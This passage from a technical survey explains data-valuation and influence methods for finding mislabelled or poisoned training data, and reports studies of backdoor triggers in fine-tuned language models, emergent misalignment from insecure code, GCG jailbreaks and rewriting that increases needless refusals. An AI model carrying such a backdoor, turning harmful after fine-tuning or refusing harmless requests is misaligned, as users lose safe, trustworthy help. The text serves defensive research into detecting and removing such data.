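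*Data Banzhaf* changes the weights. The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so for the bank the empty set counts as much as all the subsets of 500 rows put together. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\big]$$

In the three-example case, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same: 0.15, 0.15 and −0.1. In a large data set, however, nearly all subsets contain about half the examples, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures what an example adds to half the data. This can make it more stable. When Zhang and colleagues added a distant cluster of randomly labelled points to a data set, the new points got Banzhaf values of zero and the original points' values stayed the same. The Shapley values of the original points fell by more than 25% in total, because some of the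 credit went to the new points.

*Data-OOB* needs no validation set. It trains many simple models, each on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement, so that each model misses roughly 37% of the examples. ("OOB" stands for "out of bag", meaning outside the sample.) As Sun, Shen and Kwon, in *2D-OOB*, define it for classifiers, an example's value is the share of the models trained without it that predict its label:

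$$\phi_i^{\text{OOB}} = \frac{\sum_b \mathbf{1}[i \text{ not in sample } b]\;\mathbf{1}[h_b(x_i) = y_i]}{\sum_b \mathbf{1}[i \text{ not in sample } b]}$$

Here $h_b$ is the model trained on sample $b$. If 370 of 1,000 models were trained without row 2 and only 37 of those predict "bad risk", the row's value is 0.1. This value is closer to confident learning's out-of-sample check than to a measure of contribution to performance, and it should fail on the same uniformly wrong clusters. Sun and colleagues extend it to single cells of a table by averaging over the models that used a given column, and report that the extended version can locate the trigger inside a poisoned example.

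*DVRL*, short for data valuation using reinforcement learning, trains a second network to assign the values. In *Estimating the Impact of Training Data with Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon and Arik, 2020), this network chooses which examples the main model trains on, and its reward is the main model's performance on a small clean validation set. The method needs reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, because the choice to use or skip an example has no gradient to follow. Over many rounds, the network learns to pick the examples that raise the reward.

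Two further methods drop the model and ask how far the training data are from the validation data. *LAVA*, by Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, uses optimal transport, the least total effort needed to move one set of points onto another. The cost of moving a training example $(x_t, y_t)$ to a validation example $(x_v, y_v)$ has two parts:

$$C = d(x_t, x_v) + c\cdot \text{OT}\big(\text{training inputs labelled } y_t,\ \text{validation inputs labelled } y_v\big)$$

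LAVA's distance between two labelled examples has two parts. The first is the distance between their inputs in feature space. The second, weighted by $c$, is the distance between their labels, measured by how differently the inputs with each label are distributed. An example gets a low value if giving it more weight would increase the total distance between the data sets. The algorithm that computes the total distance produces these rates of change as a by-product, so LAVA doesn't have to solve the problem again for each example. Just and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a model's validation loss is at most the sum of its training loss, a multiple of the total distance, and an error term.

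*KAIROS*, by Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, uses a different distance, for which an example's value has a simple formula:

$$\text{value}(x_i) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_j^{\text{val}}, x_i)}_{\text{similarity to the validation set}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} k(x_j^{\text{train}}, x_i)}_{\text{similarity to the other training data}}$$

Here $k$ is a measure of similarity, and $m$ and $n$ are the sizes of the two sets. If a row's average similarity is 0.30 to the validation applications and 0.35 to the other training rows, its value is −0.05. The negative value means that rows of its type are more common in the training data than they should be. A second term lowers the value when a classifier trained on the validation set disagrees with the row's label. LAVA's shortcut is less exact than this formula. Of the 100 examples whose deletion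 most affects the distance, LAVA's top 100 included 60 and KAIROS's included 99. This doesn't show that deleting those examples would improve a model.

### Tests on wrong labels and noisy inputs

The first broad comparison was *OpenDataVal*, a benchmark by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023). They took 1,000 training examples at a time from nine data sets, corrupted 5–20% of them, and tested how well eleven methods found the corrupted examples. In one test they flipped labels, and in the other they added random noise to the inputs. An automatic rule split each method's scores into high and low groups, and examples in the low group counted as flagged.

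| Method | Uses a validation set | Wrong labels | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | yes | no better than random | no better than random |
| Data Shapley | yes | better | better |
| KNN-Shapley | yes | better | better |
| Data Banzhaf | yes | no better than random | no better than random |
| Data-OOB | no | much better | better |
| DVRL | yes | better | no better than random |
| LAVA | yes | no better than random | much better |

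No method was best at everything, and the differences were modest in absolute terms. The measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a physics data set with 20% of the labels flipped, Data-OOB scored 0.65, KNN-Shapley 0.53 and random values 0.29. The random score is about what would be expected from flagging half the data at random, which gives a recall of 50% and a precision of 20%.

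LAVA's poor result on wrong labels differs from what Just and colleagues found. They randomly reassigned the labels of a quarter of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and LAVA did better than the methods they compared it with. But even in that test, with 2,000 clean validation images, LAVA had to remove half the data set to catch 80% of the mislabelled images, a precision of 40% compared with 25% for random deletion.

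Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024) tried to handle damaged labels and damaged inputs at once in *LossVal*. Their method gives each training example a weight and learns the weights while it trains the model. It multiplies the weighted loss by the squared transport distance between the weighted training inputs and the validation inputs, so an example can lose weight because its label fits badly or because its input is unlike the validation inputs. They tested it against ten older methods on six classification and six regression data sets, and report that it performed comparably to the best of them. Its main advantage is that it needs only one training run, whereas Data-OOB trained 1,000 networks in the same tests.

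Zhu and colleagues later ran KAIROS on the same benchmark, using two image datasets and two text datasets with 20% of the examples corrupted. It came first in six of eight tests and second in the other two. The four methods they compared it with did about as well as random values when there was noise in the inputs of AG News, a set of news articles.

Zhang and colleagues question whether these tests measure the right thing, and distinguish finding wrong labels from finding labels that affect the model's performance. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, a subset's soft-label utility is the share of neighbours with the right label, while its hard-label utility is 1 if the majority vote is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose row 2 is the only mislabelled row among twenty similar ones. It lowers the share, so its soft-label value falls, but it almost never changes the vote, so its hard-label value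 stays near zero.

With 5% of the labels flipped in CIFAR-10, soft-label Shapley found 73% of the flipped labels at a precision of 36%, an F1 score of 0.48. Hard-label Banzhaf scored 0.09, the same as random values. Zhang and colleagues then flipped the labels of the lowest-valued examples, as a developer might do to correct them, and measured the classifier's accuracy. Flipping the first few labels that soft-label Shapley picked often didn't change accuracy, although many of them were wrong. The examples that hard-label Banzhaf picked were often not the ones that had been flipped on purpose, but changing their labels raised accuracy considerably.

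Wang and colleagues found something similar in 2021. On a collection of spam and ordinary e-mail with 15% of the labels flipped, their method found fewer wrong labels than the best detectors, yet a model trained on the remaining data was about as accurate. A developer who wants better predictions and has money for only a few expert reviews should therefore prefer the hard-label value, though it is a bad choice for auditing the labels themselves. How much either a developer or an auditor would find depends heavily on the data. Across Zhang and colleagues' twelve data sets, the best F1 score of any method ranged from 0.09 to 0.52.

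### Why ordinary accuracy can miss a backdoor

A planted example is the extreme case of one that is bad but makes no difference to accuracy. The argument that data values will miss it has five steps:

1. An example's value is its average effect on validation accuracy.
2. The validation set contains no triggers, since the developer doesn't know what the trigger is.
3. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.
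4. Adding a planted example therefore barely changes validation accuracy, whatever other examples are in the training set.
5. Its value is close to zero, so it doesn't stand out from harmless examples that repeat what others already teach.

Khan and Abusaqer's stamped digits support the third step. If the fourth step held exactly, the Shapley value would be zero by the null-player axiom.

But the fourth step is too strong for dirty-label poisons. Khan and Abusaqer's result is for a full training set, from which the model has learned the trigger. A model trained on a small subset with only one or two of the broker's rows hasn't learned it, so there row 4 is just a poor risk with the wrong label, and it lowers accuracy. Data Shapley gives small subsets a lot of weight, so row 4 may well get a negative value. Data Banzhaf should be worse at finding such rows, because nearly every subset it averages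 over contains about half of the planted rows.

If anything, the argument understates the problem for clean-label poisons. Row 5 helps the model judge ordinary applicants, so its value may be clearly positive. A bank that ranked its rows by value would then keep row 5 ahead of many harmless rows.

The fifth step depends on the size of the data set. In a small one, each good example adds something, so a planted example that adds nothing can end up at the bottom of the ranking. Wang and colleagues relied on this in *DataSifter*, a method for finding backdoors and other bad data. It trains models on 4,000 random subsets, tests each model on 300 clean validation images, and uses the results to train a network that predicts the utility of any subset. It then searches for the group of images with the lowest predicted utility. Evaluating whole groups also avoids the problem of planted examples that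 each look dispensable.

DataSifter's main backdoor test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them poisoned. To find 90% of the poisoned images, DataSifter had to inspect about half as many images as the other data-valuation methods. A second test used 500 images, including 50 cat pictures poisoned by a feature collision with a particular frog. DataSifter found 90% of these after inspecting about a quarter as many images as the other methods needed. Both tests favour the defender, because a large share of the images was poisoned (20% and 10%) and the sets were so small that each clean image still had some value to the model. In a set of 50,000, the value of a typical clean image would also be close to zero.

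Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on choosing data by individual values. For any data set of four or more examples, there is some utility function for which picking the examples with the highest Shapley values gives the worst possible subset of its size. For a smaller example, suppose that example 1 alone has a utility of 7, and examples 2 and 3 have 5 each. Together, 2 and 3 have a utility of 10, while any pair that includes 1 has 9. The best single example is 1, but the best pair leaves it out, so picking from the top of one ranking cannot give the best choice at both sizes. The proof covers the worst case, and it concerns choosing good data more than deleting bad data.

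### Finding poison by its distance from trusted data

The argument above doesn't apply to LAVA and KAIROS, because they measure how a training example differs from the validation set, so it doesn't matter that accuracy stays the same. The lack of triggers in the validation set hides a backdoor from an accuracy-based value, but it helps a defender who uses these methods, because images with triggers have no close match there.

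Just and colleagues added a square trigger to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 5% of the set, and relabelled them as aeroplanes. The 20% of images with the lowest LAVA values included at least 80% of the poisoned ones. They attribute this partly to LAVA's use of both features and labels. A dog picture with the trigger still looks like a dog, which puts it far from real aeroplanes, while its false label puts it far from real dogs. The result therefore depends a good deal on the attack using false labels (a dirty-label attack). The method also needed 10,000 clean validation images, and removing 2,000 poisoned images would mean discarding 10,000 in total, a precision of about 20%.

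The LAVA paper also tests a feature collision attack, which blends a picture of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs. LAVA had to remove 11,000 images to catch 80% of the poisoned ones, so only about one in 275 removed images was poisoned. The other methods needed to remove far more. Deleting a fifth of the data to get rid of 40 images is not worthwhile, but the ranking could still help an inspector decide where to start.

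Zhu and colleagues made the task harder by allowing only 300 clean validation examples for 10,000 training examples. They tested four attacks. Two were a BadNets trigger and a clean-label collision like the one above, each on 3% of a set of images. The third was a clean-label attack on 10% of a set of news articles, with a style of writing as the trigger. The fourth put harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of a language model. KAIROS did well on all four. LAVA matched it on the fine-tuning data and was slightly ahead early in the ranking on the collision attack, but it was much worse on BadNets and the writing style. Data-OOB did poorly on both clean-label attacks, as one would expect of a method that checks labels, and they could not apply it to the language model because training so many copies would have taken too much compute.

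LAVA did poorly on BadNets despite its success against the square trigger. One likely reason is the size of the validation set. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, with noisy film reviews, LAVA needed 9,000 clean examples to match the detection accuracy that KAIROS reached with 30.

Neither LAVA nor KAIROS can find a poisoned example that looks like trusted data in the feature space it uses. The LAVA paper says that attacks designed to keep poisoned examples close to clean ones could defeat its method. Such attacks should also work against KAIROS, since its formula consists of similarities. For example, both methods miss row 5 if the feature space rounds off the amount.

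### Errors in the validation set

Most of these values depend on the validation set as much as on the training data. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the validation inputs and left the training data unchanged. The Shapley values shrank toward zero rather than varying at random, and fewer were positive. The effect appeared in a synthetic data set and six real ones, including one on credit-card defaults.

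Shen and colleagues trace this effect to how noise in the validation set changes which training examples are nearest to each validation example. Near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions begin to cancel. Further from the boundary, credit is spread more thinly and fewer training examples have a positive total. If a bank deletes every row with a value below zero, noise in the validation set could cause it to delete good rows. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread and the original share of positive values. However, it takes both from a clean version of the validation set, and a developer who had one would use it to compute the values. They tested only KNN-Shapley, so it is unclear how far the result applies to values computed with other models.

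Bias in the validation set can reverse the values. If the senior officers share the bias against South, the rows that make the model fairer to South lower its measured accuracy and get negative values.

Contribution scores can also be reversed when training and validation labels mean different things. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026) found this in *CAVA* with *complementary labels*, which name a class that an image does not belong to, such as "not a truck". Such a class is often quicker to pick than the right one, but the label is harmful if it names the true class by mistake. In the validation set, the label "truck" means that the picture shows a truck. KNN-Shapley gives credit to training images whose labels agree with nearby validation images, so a truck labelled "not a truck" seems to agree with the validation trucks around it. As a result, KNN-Shapley ranked the errors as the most valuable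 data in every data set they tried.

For LAVA the outcome depends on how common the errors are. With $M$ equally common classes and an error rate of $\eta$, the label part of its distance has an effective weight proportional to

$$\alpha = \frac{M\eta - 1}{M - 1}$$

With ten classes, $\alpha$ is positive when more than 10% of the labels are wrong, and errors then get low values, as they should. At exactly 10%, the labels give no information. Below 10%, $\alpha$ is negative and errors get higher values than valid labels. Artificial tests often use an error rate like 25%, where LAVA seems to work, but human annotators mislabeled only 4.0% and 2.3% of the data in two real collections. Data-OOB, by contrast, works only when errors are rare.

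CAVA, the corrected method, flags an image if its label rules out the class that is most likely based on the validation images. With 5% of the complementary labels in CIFAR-10 wrong, a model trained on all the data had an accuracy of 39%, and one trained after CAVA's removals reached 82%. Removing a similar share by LAVA's values made the model worse. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary classifier trained on the validation set finds the errors just as well, so the gain comes from reading the labels correctly and not from optimal transport. Complementary labels are a special case, but any developer can easily take the precaution of planting a few known errors, at a realistic rate, and checking that they rank at the bottom.

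### Contributors who are paid by value

A market for training data can also pay contributors according to the estimated value of their data, which gives them a reason to manipulate the estimates. They can choose data to suit the validation set, submit the same data under several names, or add exact or slightly altered copies. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies the last two methods.

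In the simplest example, a model is worthless without the data of both A and B, so each gets half under the Shapley value. If A divides the same data between two accounts, all three accounts are needed and each gets a third. A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the model has not improved. No payment rule can therefore always pay each reported account its exact Shapley value while never rewarding anyone for using extra accounts. Under the raw Banzhaf value, A would gain nothing in this example by splitting into two accounts and would receive less in total by splitting into more.

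One remedy for duplicate submissions is to group those that appear to be copies or variants of the same data, based on evidence such as file fingerprints, similarity in feature space or records of origin. Each group gets one value, calculated from a standard version of its contents, so additional copies earn nothing. In tests with artificial data, submitting duplicates or near-duplicates under several names earned contributors 1.74 times their honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times with grouping.

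Grouping by similarity doesn't help when a contributor splits a data set into parts that have nothing in common, as A did. The market then needs evidence about the accounts themselves, such as verified identities. Grouping can also wrongly merge honest contributors whose data happen to be alike. Burnat and Davidson tested whether the payments were fair, but if the developer trains the final model on all the submitted data, the extra copies still influence it, even though nobody was paid for them.

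## Influence on a particular behaviour

Data values are based on a model's average performance, which a backdoor barely changes. A developer who has seen the model do something wrong can instead ask which training examples made that output more likely. Suppose the bank discovers that its model approved a heavily indebted applicant who asked for 20,077. Row 5 helped cause this approval, even though it may have raised the model's average accuracy.

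*Influence* is an estimate of how much a particular output would change if the developer removed a training example or gave it more weight. The output can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so the same calculation applies to an approval gap between social groups or the mistakes of a model trained on human ratings.

### The influence function

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026). In *influence functions*, Anthropic presents them as a top-down way to study large language models, starting from observable behaviour.

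The derivation starts from the fact that training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples. To see what example $z_i$ contributes, give its loss $L$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(z_j,\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z_i,\theta)\right]$$

At the minimum, the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero:

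$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L(z_j,\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term becomes $H\,d\theta/d\epsilon$, where $H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The second term becomes the gradient of the example. Rearranging gives the shift in the parameters:

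$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

The last step is to ask how this shift changes the output. Take the output to be the log-probability of an unwanted answer $q$, which is minus the loss of $q$. The two minus signs cancel:

$$I(z_i, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i)$$

A positive score means that more weight on $z_i$ makes the unwanted answer more likely. Deleting $z_i$ removes its weight of $1/N$, so it should lower that answer's log-probability by about $I/N$.

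The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples already constrain each parameter. If thousands of examples affect a parameter, the loss usually curves steeply along it, and one more example hardly changes it. The same example would change the parameter much more if few others affected it. But a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too large to invert. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate the Hessian layer by layer with much smaller matrices, and other methods omit the inverse Hessian.

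### TracIn and gradient similarity

TracIn, from 2020, starts from a single training step. A step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, so it lowers the loss of $q$ by about

$$\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

TracIn adds up these products over several saved versions of the model, while gradient similarity usually uses only the final version. Many methods also replace the product with the cosine between the two gradients, which ignores their lengths. All these methods leave out the curvature, so they treat every parameter as equally easy to change.

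An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the bank's model has just two parameters, the weight on debts and the weight on amounts that end in 77. The curvature is 4 for the debts weight, because nearly every row affects it, and 0.5 for the ending weight, because only the broker's rows affect it. Each pair of numbers below is the gradient for a row with its sign reversed, which is the direction in which training on that row would push the two weights. For the unwanted approval of the 20,077 loan, the pair is (2, 1).

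| Training row | Push on debts and ending | Product | Cosine | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indebted applicant labelled "good" by a clerk's slip | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| Row 4, planted by the broker | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| Indebted applicant correctly labelled "bad" | (−2, 0) | −4 | −0.89 | −1.0 |

Row 4's influence is (2 × 1)/4 + (1 × 1)/0.5 = 2.5. The plain product ranks the clerk's slip first because the model's large error on that row makes its gradient long. Influence ranks the planted row first because few other rows constrain the weight on the ending. The cosine also ranks the planted row first here, but only narrowly.

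Deleting row 4 alone would lower the log-probability of the approval by only about 0.0025, so the bank still has to find the planted rows as a group. The formula adds up the rows' individual effects, and this sum can differ from the effect of deleting the whole group.

In practice, a poor estimate of the Hessian can be worse than none. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) leaves the Hessian out because estimating it can be unstable. The paper tests how well several methods can use a reference set of toxic exchanges to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 chat examples. Gradient similarity reached an AUPRC of 0.63, and LESS, which uses the cosine, reached 0.66. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian, scored 0.15, while guessing would score 0.007. A text-similarity model that uses no gradients scored 0.54, so gradients helped, but less than one might expect given the computation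 they require.

Kachler and colleagues' own method trains a small text model to imitate the gradient scores. It scored 0.65, close to LESS, and took about six minutes including training, compared with 80 for LESS. But its accuracy drops considerably on kinds of data it didn't see in training, which is a serious drawback for finding unexpected problems in the data.

### Tracing a backdoor from its output

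In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods can trace a language model's bad answers to planted data. They took 5,000 instructions with answers, put the trigger "TY" in front of 5% of the instructions, and changed the sentiment of their answers. They then fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the mixture (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific data set). The backdoor worked on more than 99% of new instructions with the trigger. For each bad answer, every method had to rank the training examples, ideally with the 250 planted ones at the top.

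Two further tests used the same procedure. One hid 250 harmful answers among 4,750 ordinary ones. The other added 100 false statements to 900 ordinary examples, for instance that the chemical symbol for silver is Na. These are the AUPRC figures for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models:

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | False facts about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
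| TracIn | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| LoGra (compressed gradients) | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| LESS | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| RepT (representation gradients) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Since planted examples made up 5% of the backdoor set, most of the older methods did little better than guessing there.

RepT, Li and colleagues' own method, uses the model's internal representation of a text instead of its parameters. It takes the representation of the prompt's last token (a token is a word or part of a word), which summarises what the model has read. It joins this to a gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how the representation would have to change to make that answer more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the resulting list of numbers for the training example and the one for the bad answer. Both parts contributed to the result, and averaging over all the tokens made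 it worse.

Ordinary gradient methods did poorly partly because answers varied in length. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer, and short answers tend to have larger gradients. A method that multiplies gradients can therefore rank short examples highly regardless of their content. LESS uses cosine similarity, which removes some of this effect and may explain why it did well on harmful answers. Cosine similarity didn't help much with the backdoor, which Li and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the clean and planted examples. They also argue that each example's effect is spread so thinly over billions of parameters that noise hides it.

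RepT was also much faster, taking 22 minutes to trace harmful data on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 hours for the influence function. On a model ten times as large, the influence function ran out of memory. RepT still ran, and 98.5% of its top 100 examples were harmful.

The backdoor test was easier than it sounds, though, because every planted example and every triggered prompt contained the same "TY". A simple text search would probably have found them all, but Li and colleagues compared RepT only with gradient methods. Their result is good evidence that parameter gradients can miss an obvious link between an output and its source. It doesn't show how well RepT would handle a trigger that varies in form, such as a style of writing.

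### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Even without planted examples, fine-tuning a language model on ordinary instructions can make it easier to *jailbreak*, which means using a specially written prompt to get it to answer requests it should refuse. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use a method called SimpleLoRIF to look for the examples responsible.

SimpleLoRIF compares the gradients of training examples with those of unsafe answers. To save time, it calculates gradients only for the network's last four blocks. It compresses each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 table with a random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. It then stores an approximation of that table in 64 numbers. It leaves out the Hessian because Reddy and colleagues only need a ranking. Eight graphics processors processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a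 widely used fine-tuning data set, in about an hour.

Reddy and colleagues first tested *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on computer code with security holes can start to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two such models, then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well their gradients aligned with those answers. The insecure code tended to score higher, with an AUROC of 0.604 on a Qwen model and 0.865 on a Mistral model.

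The Qwen figure is not far above guessing. The Mistral figure is much better, but the models had trained on the insecure examples and not the secure ones, so part of the difference could come from familiarity with the data. A control set of secure examples that were also in the training data would help to test this possibility.

The second test is closer to what a developer would do. Reddy and colleagues scored all of Tulu 3 against 43,469 unsafe answers from a public collection, deleted the 20% of examples that aligned most with them, and called the remainder SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned four models on it, three times each, and attacked them with GCG, a jailbreak that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

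| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% deleted | 20% deleted by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues report a relative reduction of "up to 22%". That figure is for Qwen, where the attack's success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. It fell by 7 to 8 points on the other two small models and by 4.7 on the largest, where random deletion alone accounted for 2 points. SafeTulu also lowered the success rate of a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions, by 3 to 7 points.

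The comparison with the judge calls for some caution, because much of the 20% it deleted may have been chosen at random. The judge was a language model that rated each example's safety from 0 to 5, with ties broken at random. Tulu 3 contains little openly unsafe text, so most examples probably tied at 0. The judge also deleted between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different subsets, including mathematics, code and tables, as one would expect from random deletion.

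The judge worked better with a smaller removal budget. On Llama 3.2 1B, deleting the 10% of examples it rated worst lowered the attack's success rate to 35.0%, compared with 33.7% for the gradient method's worst 10%, a difference within the margin of error. The gradient method's advantage is that it kept helping up to 20%. At 40%, the success rate was 39.0%, slightly above its starting level.

The deletions did little harm to the models' capabilities. On six tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics, coding and medicine, no model's average fell by more than one point. Qwen improved on all six, but it also did so after random deletion, and its results with the full data set varied a lot between training runs. The small models did so badly on the medical questions that a real loss would have been hard to see. Refusals of harmless requests fell slightly in three models and rose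 by less than two points in Olmo, so the models didn't become safer simply by refusing more.

It is less clear what the deleted examples had in common. In one mathematics subset, error messages from failed code were 1.7 times as common among deleted examples as among kept ones. In another subset, simple requests for a Python function were over-represented among the deleted examples. The method also deleted about 40% of two subsets designed to teach safe behaviour, including some plain refusals of harmful requests. This suggests that the score depends partly on an example's topic and not only on its effect. Reddy and colleagues present these patterns as suggestive and don't claim that any of the features causes the loss of safety.

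Whether the scores transfer between models depends on the task. Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3 with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, and the resulting data set also helped the Llama and Olmo models. In the insecure-code test, the Mistral model did almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own, reaching an AUROC of 0.832. But when the Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's answers, the AUROC fell to 0.247, meaning the secure code usually ranked as more suspicious than the insecure code. A developer who uses another model to calculate the scores could therefore delete the wrong examples.

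### Whether the methods find the right examples

The influence function is derived by assuming that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails for neural networks. Developers rarely train them to convergence, the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions, and the usual corrections change what the formula estimates. Even the exact effect of leaving out one example varies with the random choices made in training.

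Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, and checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while a keyword search achieved 100%. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were relevant, such as ones with "his" in place of "himself". Gradient similarity was the weakest of the three gradient methods, and K-FAC was the most consistent. Unlike the toxicity test, this result favours keeping the Hessian, so the quality of the Hessian approximation seems to matter more than whether one is used.

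Facts were harder to trace. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. But the models' knowledge of facts depended surprisingly little on sentences that mention both halves. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed these from Wikipedia, along with sentences that mentioned only one half if it was fairly rare, accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supports fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. If a model can learn a fact from scattered hints, no ranking can identify a few sentences responsible for it.

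Different methods also rank training examples differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, a model's internal states, text-similarity models or shared words. Rankings from the same kind of method agreed moderately, but rankings from gradient methods had a negligible correlation with those from text-similarity models.

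Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores can predict which of two examples another method ranks higher. By this measure, gradient similarity and the Hessian-based method agree well, even though their full rankings hardly correlate. They conclude that a low correlation doesn't rule out using one method in place of the other. However, the test fits a separate predictor for every query, and that predictor can learn to reverse a ranking. If it couldn't, agreement on random pairs and rank correlation would measure nearly the same thing, so reversed rankings may well explain the gap. A reversed ranking is worse for a developer than a random one because it leads to deleting the examples that counteract the unwanted behaviour.

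### What happens after deletion

The most direct test is to delete the highest-scoring examples and train again. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested seven habits that a language model showed after fine-tuning, such as leaning liberal or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned again. Except for refusing harmful requests, the habits generally persisted about as much as they did after random deletion. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained any version of "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the 10% ranked highest for that habit didn't reduce it.

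Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits earlier in training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, though some were weaker. Refusal did not increase, and it was the only habit they could remove by deleting data. The jailbreak tests on SafeTulu measure something close to refusal, so the two sets of results are compatible.

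Rosser and Lee also tested the methods on a case where they knew which data caused the problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training a model on this mixture makes it give harmful answers on other subjects. They then used each method to delete half of the data.

| Method of deletion | Risky examples deleted | Harmful answers after retraining |
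|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC deleted slightly more of the risky examples than the method in the next row, but the retrained model gave twice as many harmful answers. The share of bad data that a method finds therefore does not reliably predict how well the retrained model will behave, and this caveat also applies to RepT's near-perfect retrieval. The judge's success is consistent with the result on Tulu 3, because bad financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it, unlike the harmful examples in Tulu 3.

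Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found similar problems with EK-FAC when they tried to change how often four language models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the 2.5% of examples with the most extreme scores, or doubling their weight, had weak and unstable effects, and sometimes changed the behaviour in the wrong direction.

But Luo and colleagues argue that the examples found with the scores were useful, and that changing their weight was the wrong way to use them. When they kept the instructions but replaced the responses with ones that declined to answer, the models declined considerably more often. Replacing them with responses that did answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

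This supports using influence scores to decide where a corrected answer would help most, which could be useful to a developer who prefers relabelling to deletion, but it doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour. The benefit of choosing examples by score also varied in a further test on refusing harmful requests. On one set of such requests, rewriting the examples scored as most helpful raised a model's safety score from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples left it almost unchanged. When the new answers encouraged compliance instead, the safety score dropped to 0.33 with the chosen examples and 0.35 with random ones. The first kind of rewriting also made needless refusals more common, lowering the model's score on a test for them from 0.52 to 0.25.

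A better argument for using these methods to find poisoned examples is that a planted behaviour comes from particular examples. In Li and colleagues' test, none of the models responded to the trigger after fine-tuning on clean data, so deleting all the planted examples before training would have prevented the backdoor. A habit the model already has, however, can survive any deletion from the fine-tuning data.

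### Before and after an incident

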